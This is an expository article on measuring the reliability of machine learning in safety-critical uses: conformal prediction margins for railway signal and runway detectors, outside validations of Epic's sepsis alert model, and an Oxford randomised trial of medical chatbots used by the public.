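*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of conformal prediction by researchers from the French railway company SNCF and several partners. High-speed lines can show signals inside the cab, but fitting a whole network that way costs too much, so drivers on secondary lines still read lights beside the track. The study looked at helping those drivers with an object detector, a neural network that draws a rectangular box around each object it recognises.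 A complete system would find the signal, check its position and then read it, but the study covers only the first step. Its performance claim is roughly that when the detector finds a signal, the enlarged box contains the whole signal at least 90% of the time. This matters because later software may look only inside the box, and a tight box could cut off a lamp.

### Building the enlarged box

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works on a detector that someone has already trained:

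1. Set aside n calibration examples that played no part in training, with the true position of each signal marked by hand.
2. Run the detector on them and give each example an error score. One choice is the largest distance, in pixels, by which the signal sticks out of the predicted box on any side.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where a is the permitted error rate. Call this score q.
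4. On every new image, move all four sides of the predicted box outwards by q pixels.

Suppose there are nine calibration examples with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 pixels, and the target is 80%. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 9 pixels, and every future box grows by 9 pixels on each side.

A margin of 9 pixels is large for a distant signal and very small for a near one, so the score can instead be a fraction of the box's width or height. Another option is to calibrate the four sides separately. An error on any side makes the whole box wrong, so each side then gets only a quarter of the permitted error rate. This Bonferroni correction is safe but tends to make boxes larger than necessary.

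### Why the rate holds

Each new box is guaranteed to contain the true bounding box with probability at least 1 − a. This holds regardless of how the detector works or how accurate it is, but the boxes are larger when the detector is less accurate.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that if the examples are exchangeable, so are their error scores.

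The proof depends on where the new example's score falls when it is sorted with the n calibration scores, smallest first. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the first k places, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − a) rounded up, that probability is at least 1 − a. In the example with nine calibration scores, the new score has an 8 in 10 chance of being at most 9 pixels.

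### What a single calibration delivers

That probability is an average over all the calibration sets a railway might have drawn, but the railway would calibrate once and keep using the result. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only mean coverage, so an unlucky calibration set can leave actual coverage below target.

The size of this effect is known exactly for independent data without ties. With 999 calibration examples and a 95% target, k is 950, and the actual coverage follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution, with a mean of 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as a(1 − a)/(n + 2). Here that is 0.05 × 0.95/1,001, so the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets would give coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%, and about 8% would give less than 94%.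 With 99 examples, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points.

Choosing a higher-ranked score gives more assurance but a somewhat wider margin. For example, using the 961st score instead of the 950th gives at least 95% confidence that the real coverage is 95% or more. More calibration data make the coverage more predictable, but they don't shrink the margin to zero, because the margin depends on the size of the detector's errors.

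### Results on signals and runways

The first railway study used 1,395 images from videos of 25 French lines, including 700 for calibration and 395 for the final test. The detector, DiffusionDet, had learned to recognise traffic lights from general photographs. Before any correction, its boxes fully enclosed 10.6% of the signals it found. Adding margins to the boxes, with a target of 90%, raised this share to 92.1% when the margins were set in pixels and 89.4% when they were proportional to box size.

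The measured coverage of 89.4% is no evidence against the theory. If each image had contributed one signal, the random choice of calibration and test images would produce a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points in the measured coverage.

The proportional margins were 22% of the box's width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. A box 20 pixels wide and 40 high therefore becomes about 29 by 63, with 2.26 times the area.

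Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed this with a larger study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, using 3,414 images from 41 videos and three detectors, two of which they also retrained on railway images. The target coverage was again 90%, and actual coverage ranged from 92% to 100%. The boxes grew by 33% to 96%, measured by the square root of their area. Using the largest error per box instead of correcting the four sides separately usually helped. For DiffusionDet with pixel margins, it reduced coverage from 96% to 92% and the enlargement from 88% to 53%.

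These benchmark results come from videos that a railway enthusiast posted online, and no train used the system. The researchers picked the frames by running a detector over the videos at a sensitive setting. Signals that detectors miss completely are therefore probably rarer in the dataset than on real railways.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) later applied the same approach to runways, testing two detectors for a landing system that crops the image to the runway and then looks for its corners. The detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual benchmark measure, which accepts a box that sufficiently overlaps the true one. When a box also had to contain the entire runway, they scored about 1%. Adding conformal margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels raised the scores to between 53% and 57%. Coverage was 74% to 77%, above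 the 70% target, but that target allowed the box to cut off part of the runway three times in ten.

### Signals the detector never finds

All of these coverage figures leave out signals that the detector missed, because a margin can only enlarge a box the detector has drawn. In the larger railway study, the detector YOLOv5m appeared to need the smallest enlargement, largely because it drew few boxes and placed them accurately.

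Andéol and colleagues therefore also tried guarantees for whole images, with a related method called conformal risk control. It replaces the yes-or-no question with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image's signals that no box fully covers. The method picks the smallest margin for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible result on the new image.

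The ranking of the detectors changed completely. To cover 90% of signals on average, including missed ones, DiffusionDet's boxes had to be 2.5 to 3.2 times as large in each direction. The retrained YOLOv5m needed boxes 13 to 14 times as large, too large to locate anything. Without railway training, YOLOv5m and another detector could not reach 90% with any margin, because an image with signals but no boxes counts as a total failure however large the other boxes are.

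A partial remedy is to calibrate how readily the detector reports an object. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, first set the reporting threshold and then the margin and a list of possible object types. On everyday photographs, with a permitted error rate of 10%, the combined error rates were between 8.3% and 10.0%. But one version, which required at least as many boxes as real objects, kept an average of 26 boxes per image. Andéol and Masséna (2025), in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, applied the same framework to railway signals. The 2023 guarantees did not limit false alarms, and a driver who gets too many may stop paying attention.

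### Confidence scores and ensembles

Detectors already attach a confidence score to each box, but a further method is needed because the score doesn't show how many pixels the edge of the box may be off. The score combines the network's estimates of how likely the box is to contain an object and how likely that object is to be of the stated type. These estimates are also unreliable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that neural networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong.

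Developers can recalibrate scores on held-out data. If 70% of the boxes scored near 0.9 are correct, the system can show 0.7 instead. Isotonic regression does this by fitting a curve that never decreases, so a box with a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. The corrected score is still an average over boxes with similar scores, and it depends on future conditions resembling the calibration data. Conformal prediction also depends on this, but its guarantee holds exactly for any number of calibration examples.

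An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Where the models disagree, the training data was probably insufficient to determine the answer. Their disagreement can identify unusual images, which a fixed conformal margin cannot do. However, training and running several models takes a lot of computation, and the amount of disagreement does not guarantee an error rate. Models trained on the same images can also agree on the same mistake.

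Conformal prediction works well with a detector's own uncertainty estimates. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) used a road-scene detector that estimates the uncertainty σ of each box edge in a single pass, without an ensemble. They divided each calibration error by σ, found the quantile q of the results, and gave new predictions a margin of q × σ, so harder objects get wider margins. On KITTI, a driving dataset, this raised the average overlap between the enlarged and true boxes from 75.0% to 80.4%. Coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still well above the guaranteed 60% (the researchers allowed a 10% error rate on each of the four sides). Recalibrating σ beforehand hardly changed the overlap. The guarantee holds even when σ is inaccurate, although the boxes then fit less well.

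### Night, fog and rare signals

"Each box has a 95% chance of containing the signal" describes an average across all images, but it is easy to misread as a statement about the particular box on the screen. If a tenth of images come from night runs, coverage of 97% by day and 77% by night still averages 95%. A driver at night would then be relying on a figure of 95% when the actual coverage is 77% throughout the journey.

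Andéol and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that no method can give a guarantee for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. Margins scaled by σ often help with hard cases, but they carry the same average guarantee as fixed margins.

A railway can get guarantees for separate groups, such as day and night, by calibrating a margin for each one on its own data. A 95% target requires at least 19 examples per group, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error among them. About one in seven calibration sets of that size would give real coverage below 90%. There may not be even 19 examples of a rare signal type in fog at night, and cases outside the chosen groups still have only an average guarantee.

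The software also has to determine which group a new case belongs to. A clock can identify night, but the detector has to predict the type of signal. To handle this, Ries and colleagues built a conformal set of possible object types and used the largest margin that any of them required. On KITTI, this raised coverage from 72% to 76% and lowered the overlap from 80.4% to 76.7%. They did not try it on their other two datasets, where the detector's classifications were less certain and the sets would have been larger.

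### Video frames and changing conditions

Neighbouring video frames are not independent. The 2023 researchers left at least three seconds between selected frames in the first study and five in the second. This removes most near-duplicates, but frames from one journey still share a camera, weather and line. The studies describe splits by image rather than by line, so calibration and test images may come from the same journey. Tests on lines absent from the calibration data would give better evidence to a railway that plans to use the system elsewhere.

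*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that the method still gives a weaker guarantee when data are dependent. Coverage is at least 1 − a minus three error terms. If the terms add up to two percentage points, a 95% guarantee becomes 93%. It is hard to show that they are that small for a particular set of videos.

Drift, a gradual distribution shift after calibration, is more serious. New lamps, a replaced camera or summer foliage can all make errors larger than the calibration scores indicate. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions stop matching the calibration data, but a mismatch with only the training data just makes the predictions less precise. Ries and colleagues took a detector trained on one driving dataset and both calibrated and tested it on another, called CODA. Coverage stayed between 69% and 72%, above the 60% guarantee, though the boxes fitted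 much less tightly than on KITTI.

The obvious response is to recalibrate regularly on recent, labelled images. An adaptive version does this continuously by changing the permitted error rate after every prediction:

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(a − e_t)

Here a is the long-run target miss rate, a_t is the working rate used for prediction t, e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With a = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which widens later boxes, and each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. The working rate stays within narrow bounds as long as the method makes boxes unlimited when the rate falls below zero and empty when it rises above one. The long-run share of misses must then approach 5%, even if the data are not exchangeable.

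This result is strong, but it applies to the long run. When fog sets in, the boxes widen only after misses. The rule also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, which a train doesn't automatically get. A detailed map of signal positions or a later, closer image might provide it, though errors in either would affect the adjustment.

The railway could also use a runtime monitor to stop relying on the detector in conditions it cannot handle, for example by handing control back to the driver in fog. Dario and colleagues divide these monitors into those that check whether operating conditions are as intended, those that look for inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for signs that the model itself is failing. A monitor will make mistakes of its own. The railway should calibrate the margin only on images that the monitor accepts, because the detector will act only on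 those.

### Why 95% is far from a safety target

Suppose a train passes 100 signals and each enlarged box independently has a 95% chance of containing its signal. On average, five boxes per journey will fail to contain their signals, and the chance that none will fail is 0.6%.

A camera sees each signal in many frames, but a dirty lens or a branch in front of the signal would probably spoil five frames in a row. Multiplying the error rates for those frames treats the failures as independent and puts the chance of five consecutive failures at about three in ten million, which is far too optimistic.

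A much lower error rate requires far more calibration data. If a railway could accept one failure per million signals, the method would need at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration examples, and only a box covering the entire image carries the guarantee. The larger railway study had at most 1,914 calibration images. Boxes also grow well before the error rate reaches that limit. When Ries and colleagues halved the permitted error on each side from 10% to 5%, coverage on KITTI rose from 76% to 88%, but the overlap fell from 76.7% to 70.2% even with scaled margins.

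Coverage also differs from an accident rate, because a box that cuts off the edge of a signal post may do no harm, and later software can still read red as green when the box contains the whole signal. To estimate an accident rate from coverage, a railway would need evidence about the colour reading, the driver's response and the braking system. Andéol and colleagues suggested in 2023 that covering most of a signal might be enough in practice, which would make lower error rates easier to reach, but they thought conformal prediction alone was unlikely to achieve a low enough risk.

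Aircraft navigation traditionally holds this kind of bound to a stricter standard. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on the error in an aircraft's position and orientation when these are estimated from runway images. The limits are meant to hold even when some measurements have undetected faults. Conformal prediction gives no such protection against faults that were absent from the calibration data.

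## Hospital sepsis alerts: vendor figures and outside checks

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic sepsis model when outsiders published a large test of it. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics reduce deaths. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. It is a logistic regression that recalculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for every patient several times an hour. Each hospital picks a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert.

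Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Medical Xpress (2021). In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They found an area under the curve of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), which is too far below Epic's range for sampling error to explain.

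That result is for version 1 of Epic's product, and Epic released version 2 in 2022. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Area under the curve

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 4, 7 and 9, and four without it score 1, 3, 5 and 8. These patients form twelve pairs of one with sepsis and one without, and the patient with sepsis scores higher in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

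The area under the curve (AUC) takes its name from a graph that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs ranked correctly. Because the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, it is convenient for comparing models. But a hospital has to choose a threshold, and its nurses can't tell from the AUC how many alerts they will get or how many will be right.

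### Why one alert in eight was right

The Michigan hospital used a threshold of 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%. In total, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%). These included 6,128 false alarms among the 35,903 stays without sepsis, so its specificity was 83%.

The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

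PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Of 1,000 stays, 70 involve sepsis, and the model flags 33% of those, or 23. It also flags 17% of the other 930, or 158. So 23 of the 181 flagged stays, about one in eight, involve sepsis.

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common sepsis is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about one alert in 26 would be right on a ward where 2% of patients get sepsis, and about one in three where 20% do.

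A correct alert is of little use if the doctors already know the patient has sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, and there was one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. This is probably the study's closest measure of what a hospital hopes to gain from the software.

### Why the vendor's figure was higher

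Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan team used criteria based on infection, vital signs and organ damage.

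The definition of sepsis alone can change the AUC substantially. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. For the same visits and scores, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, and 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition. They also cite an earlier study of version 1 at another hospital, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

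Measured performance also depends on case mix, the kinds of patients a hospital sees. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Most of them were at low risk, so the model could easily rank them below the patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Very sick patients can look septic without having sepsis, and a study of version 1 at nine hospitals, described by Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

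Researchers must also decide whether to score each patient once or score every prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both with version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Scoring per patient gave an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every correct one, while scoring per prediction gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one.

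The per-patient method takes a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those patients left within 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. Scoring every prediction avoids this bias, although the result depends on the time windows the researchers choose. The Michigan team's 0.63 was a per-stay figure, so the choice of unit probably isn't why it was low.

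### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, which led to what researchers call label leakage. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model then appears to have predicted sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital to calculate the model's accuracy three times. Each time, they ignored scores after a different point in the stay, to see how the cutoff affected accuracy. They defined the first sign of treatment as an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen.

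| Scores included | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 (0.86–0.87) | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 (0.61–0.63) | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 (0.46–0.48) | 20% | 5% |

All three intervals are narrow, and all are for the same software at the same hospital. The first row includes scores from after patients had developed sepsis, so it provides almost no evidence of how well the software predicts sepsis. In the last row, the software performs no better than chance.

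The drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 is not all due to leakage, because less information is available earlier in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's.

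The test may also be too strict. In 47% of septic stays, the first sign of recognition was a lactate test, which a doctor may order to find out whether there is a problem. When the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids as recognition, the AUC was still poor, at 0.55.

On the other hand, counting an alert as early whenever it comes before the patient meets the formal criteria is too lenient. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the patient met that definition could therefore count as early in a study but come four hours after clinicians would have started treatment. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024)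 found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that version 1 gave a median warning of zero minutes at two county emergency departments.

### What a new hospital should expect

The best evidence on variation between sites comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 at four US health systems under the same definition of sepsis. Each system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%.

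| Health system | Visits | AUC (95% interval) | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

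MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital copying another's setting could get a very different sensitivity.

The intervals don't contradict each other, even though they don't overlap. Wong and colleagues calculated each one by resampling visits from a single health system, so it reflects only chance variation in which patients came to that system. Epic's original figures and the 2021 Michigan result could likewise both be correct for their own patients and definitions. When the researchers ran version 1 at these four systems, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, which includes all of Epic's range and comes close to Michigan's 0.63.

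A fifth hospital needs an interval that includes the differences between sites. A random-effects model provides one by treating the hospitals as a sample from a larger population, just as NIST's mixed models treat benchmark questions:

logit(A_i) = μ + u_i + e_i, where u_i ~ Normal(0, τ²)

A_i is the AUC measured at hospital i, and logit(A) is ln(A / (1 − A)), the same log-odds scale as in NIST's models. μ is the average over all hospitals, u_i is how far hospital i's true value lies from that average, and e_i is sampling error. The 95% prediction interval for a new hospital is:

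μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated average, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are few sites. The four systems in the table average 1.97 on the logit scale, or an AUC of 0.88. Sampling error is tiny, so τ is almost exactly the standard deviation of the four values, 0.42. SE is 0.42/√4, or 0.21, and t for four sites is 3.18. The interval is 1.97 ± 1.49, which converts to an AUC between 0.62 and 0.97.

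That range is very wide for a study of 227,091 visits. More visits at the same four systems would hardly narrow it. More hospitals would help, but if the spread between them stayed the same, even hundreds of sites would leave a range of about 0.76 to 0.94. The confidence interval from these four systems, 0.79 to 0.93, is for the average hospital, so a buyer who mistakes it for a forecast of how the system will perform at their own hospital will be overconfident.

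Four sites are too few for this calculation. A more cautious convention, with a multiplier of 4.30, puts the lower end just below 0.5. The method also assumes that the new hospital resembles those in the study, all large systems that had fine-tuned the model. A hospital can make a better guess by looking at which sites it resembles. The two lower AUCs came from academic centres that take complex cases, and the two higher ones came from systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department.

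Prediction models normally lose some accuracy in a new setting. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues reviewed models for intensive care and found that the AUC fell by 0.037 on average in outside data. The 2021 result for Epic's model was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's original figures.

### The revised model

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which it outperformed at all four health systems in the 2026 study. Version 2 uses an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues report AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's internal tests, while Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.88. Most outside results have matched or beaten those figures.

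It also seems to depend less on doctors having acted first. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop for scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but under Sepsis-3 the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order. They conclude that there was no significant loss before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result unless a lactate order doesn't count as recognition.

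The 60% sensitivity in the four-system study excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria before a blood count was available, because Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour until then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them all as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

Live alerts can also distort the test. Sepsis-3 identifies infection partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, it can help create the case it is then counted as predicting. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, though the sites had already been using version 1 alerts. The Mass General Brigham and Boston-area studies avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from staff.

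The old results still affect the model's reputation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic tools and found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the interval Epic had reported. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies covered first-generation models and that the current one allows local customisation. The reply is fair regarding version 2's AUC, but it doesn't address false alarms, since at least 74% of alerts were wrong at every site in the four-system study. All of this evidence concerns accuracy, and it would take a randomised trial to show whether the alerts save lives.

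Epic and its critics agree that hospitals should test the model on their own patients, and a silent run lets them do this fairly quickly. By a standard approximation, about 250 sepsis cases are enough to estimate an AUC near 0.85 to within 0.03. The three Boston-area hospitals had 1,049 septic stays in eleven weeks, so they would have needed less than three weeks to collect that many cases.

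## Medical chatbots: exam scores and a randomised trial with the public

Unlike the Epic sepsis alert, which goes to a nurse or doctor, a chatbot that gives medical advice to the public usually has a user with no medical training, and it relies almost entirely on what that person types. The language models behind such chatbots do very well on questions from medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success carries over to helping people work out what is wrong and where to get treatment. They ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, which they preregistered by putting the design and planned analysis on record before collecting data.

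### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home who has to decide whether to seek care. The conditions ranged from a common cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario included irrelevant details, such as the patient's degree course, so participants had to pick out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right action out of five: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key.

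The researchers recruited participants online, paid them £2.25 each and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

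An action counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. An answer about conditions counted as correct if any condition the participant named matched the answer key. Software did the matching to allow for misspellings, and it made four mistakes in a hand-checked sample of 200 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
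| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

In the model-alone tests, the researchers gave each model the full text of each scenario and asked it the questions participants had to answer, 60 times per scenario. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%.

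The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the three chatbot groups combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right (odds of 0.5), about 47% of the control group's were right (odds of 0.88).

None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right action. Over all 2,400 responses, 43.0% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm of a few percentage points from the chatbots, because with 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5.6 points either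 way.

The drop from 95% to under 34.5% is the most striking result, but it should be discounted somewhat. A longer list of conditions is more likely to include a match, and participants who used a chatbot listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The researchers also added the model-alone tests after preregistering the trial. The drop was much smaller for the choice of action, from 56% to under 44.2%, and a long list doesn't help there. The comparison with the control group has neither problem, because both groups were people answering under the same rules and the researchers had planned it in advance.

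### Where the right answers were lost

Some of the loss occurred before the chatbot had said anything useful. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and further symptoms came up later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

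An even larger loss came after the chatbots made their suggestions. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but at best about half of those conversations ended with the participant naming one. Relevant conditions were hard to pick out because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

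StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), a blog post about the trial, discusses whether the questions or the answers were at fault. One pair of conversations suggests both were. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly sent one of them to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue. Even without that clue, the advice to lie down was dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

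Users' opinions were a poor guide to performance. People in the GPT-4o group did worse than the control group at naming conditions, but were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers checked whether either of two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. A model's MedQA score was higher than its users' score in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases the model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. Exam scores and user scores were largely uncorrelated across scenarios.

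The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because some scenarios had few matching questions, with only six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain. A score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points either way, and noise that large would hide a moderate relationship.

The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which the researchers told to play a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 simulated conversations, these patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, considerably better than the human participants. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

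A simulation that gives inflated scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard for people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy in each scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rises by one percentage point for each point of simulated accuracy, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulation has no predictive value. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

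This test used only one simulator and one set of instructions, so others might do better. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes growing evidence that models prompted to act as users are too predictable, cooperative and well organised. It also describes UserLM, a model trained on the human side of real chatbot conversations, which writes more realistic messages. But realistic wording doesn't guarantee realistic failure rates, and checking those would take another comparison with people.

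*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that even a test's format can affect how well chatbots score at recognising urgent cases. The study used written cases and had no human participants.

### Ten scenarios are a small sample

The published interval of 1.45 to 2.13 was calculated as if the 2,400 responses were independent. They were not quite independent, since most participants gave two, but a bigger problem is that the trial covered only ten medical scenarios. The interval reflects the number of people sampled but not the number of scenarios, and adding participants would not increase the range of medical situations tested.

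A score of 34% on 600 independent responses has a margin of error of 3.8 points either way. If the ten scenarios are instead treated as a random sample of those people might face, and accuracy varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of, say, 20 points, the margin becomes 2.26 × 20/√10, or about 14 points, where 2.26 is the multiplier for a sample of ten.

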